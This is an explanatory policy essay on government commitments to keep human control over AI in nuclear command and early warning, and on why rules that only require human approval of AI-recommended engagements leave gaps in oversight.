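Governments have promised more about nuclear weapons than about other autonomous systems, but most of these promises are political statements that no court or inspector can enforce.

In a joint paper to a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration made almost the same promise in its review of nuclear policy that year, and the British government separately said that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In the fiscal 2025 defence law, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

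On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had agreed on this publicly. They did not sign a treaty or arrange any inspections, and Biden left office two months later.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and to make that policy public. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it that November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December by a similar margin. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control, so its vote does not mean that it favours automated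 launch.

### Russia's and China's own positions

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. It also lists conditions under which Russia might use them, including reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies. Sensors and software may supply the information that satisfies this condition.

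On other autonomous weapons, Russia said at UN talks in Geneva in 2022 that human control is important but that each state should choose what form that control takes. It opposes a new treaty and considers existing international law sufficient. The US position at the time, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", also left the military to decide how much control was enough.

In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described them narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed people's expectations.

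If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover very little. It would not cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because an operator can abort a missile in flight, or any other system with a working off switch. Militaries have little reason to build a weapon they cannot stop, so China could support such a ban and continue to develop most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces want.

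None of the three governments can easily check what the others do. An inspector can count missile silos from satellite images, but a software update could turn a computer that recommends launches into one that orders them. A state might be able to show visitors a physical barrier, such as a launch console that needs two people to turn keys, without revealing its software, but this would be evidence only about the last step before launch.

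### Which steps the nuclear rules cover

The difference between "informing" a decision and making one matters because the president's decision is the last of many steps.

| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Does it reach warning and assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if the action counts as "critical" |
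| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No |

A government could honour the two narrower commitments and still let AI discard doubtful satellite tracks, estimate whether an attack is under way and rank the possible responses. In the invented example of two warning sensors, a shared software fault cut the chance that a double alarm was real from about 91% to about 9%. The Senate committee's ban would not apply to that software, because the software only reports. The president would still make the decision, as the law required, but might wrongly believe that two independent sensors had confirmed the attack.

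The 2022 paper covers much more because it includes informing the decision. But it does not define "critical", and involving a person would not necessarily expose a shared fault. It would help to require someone to compare the sensors' original reports, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, before the president receives a recommendation.

A ban on all AI in early warning would be a mistake if it kept out software that removes false alarms. A government could allow the software to flag a doubtful track but require it to keep the original data visible.

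The fiscal 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess "major" AI systems, which might catch some faults. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that this duty applies only to systems with at least 500 users a year. A program that advises a small group of warning officers or nuclear planners could fall below that number, even though a mistake in it could matter more than one in an office tool with 100,000 users. The Pentagon also has until January 2028 to complete the assessments.

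### What an approval rule leaves out

Rules that require a person to approve an engagement have a similar gap. If a rule required only human approval, an officer with three seconds and just the computer's label would satisfy it as fully as an officer with a minute and independent data for one target.

An officer in a hurry is likely to accept most of the computer's recommendations, even without automation bias. If the software is wrong, the officer's approval may do little except make them responsible for the mistake. The Army's recommended reprimand for the tactical director in 2003 shows how this can happen.

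It would not make sense for a law to set the same minimum review time for every weapon, because a minute that is ample for some decisions would be a fatal delay in others. But a law could require the military to measure how long operators have and how many planted errors they catch, and to publish the results or at least give them to Congress. The Senate committee's demand for "adequate" monitoring data would be a start if the Pentagon interpreted it to include evidence from sources other than the system that made the recommendation. Where people cannot review individual targets, as with interceptors in orbit, the senior officials who approve the weapon could examine its preset rules in the same way.

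Reviewers would also need to examine a system's objective, because the system can have a supervisor, an off switch and a complete record of its targets and still use a score that barely penalises wrong engagements. The two reviews under Directive 3000.09 would be a natural time to ask what penalty the designers set for shooting down a friendly aircraft, but the directive does not specifically require that question.
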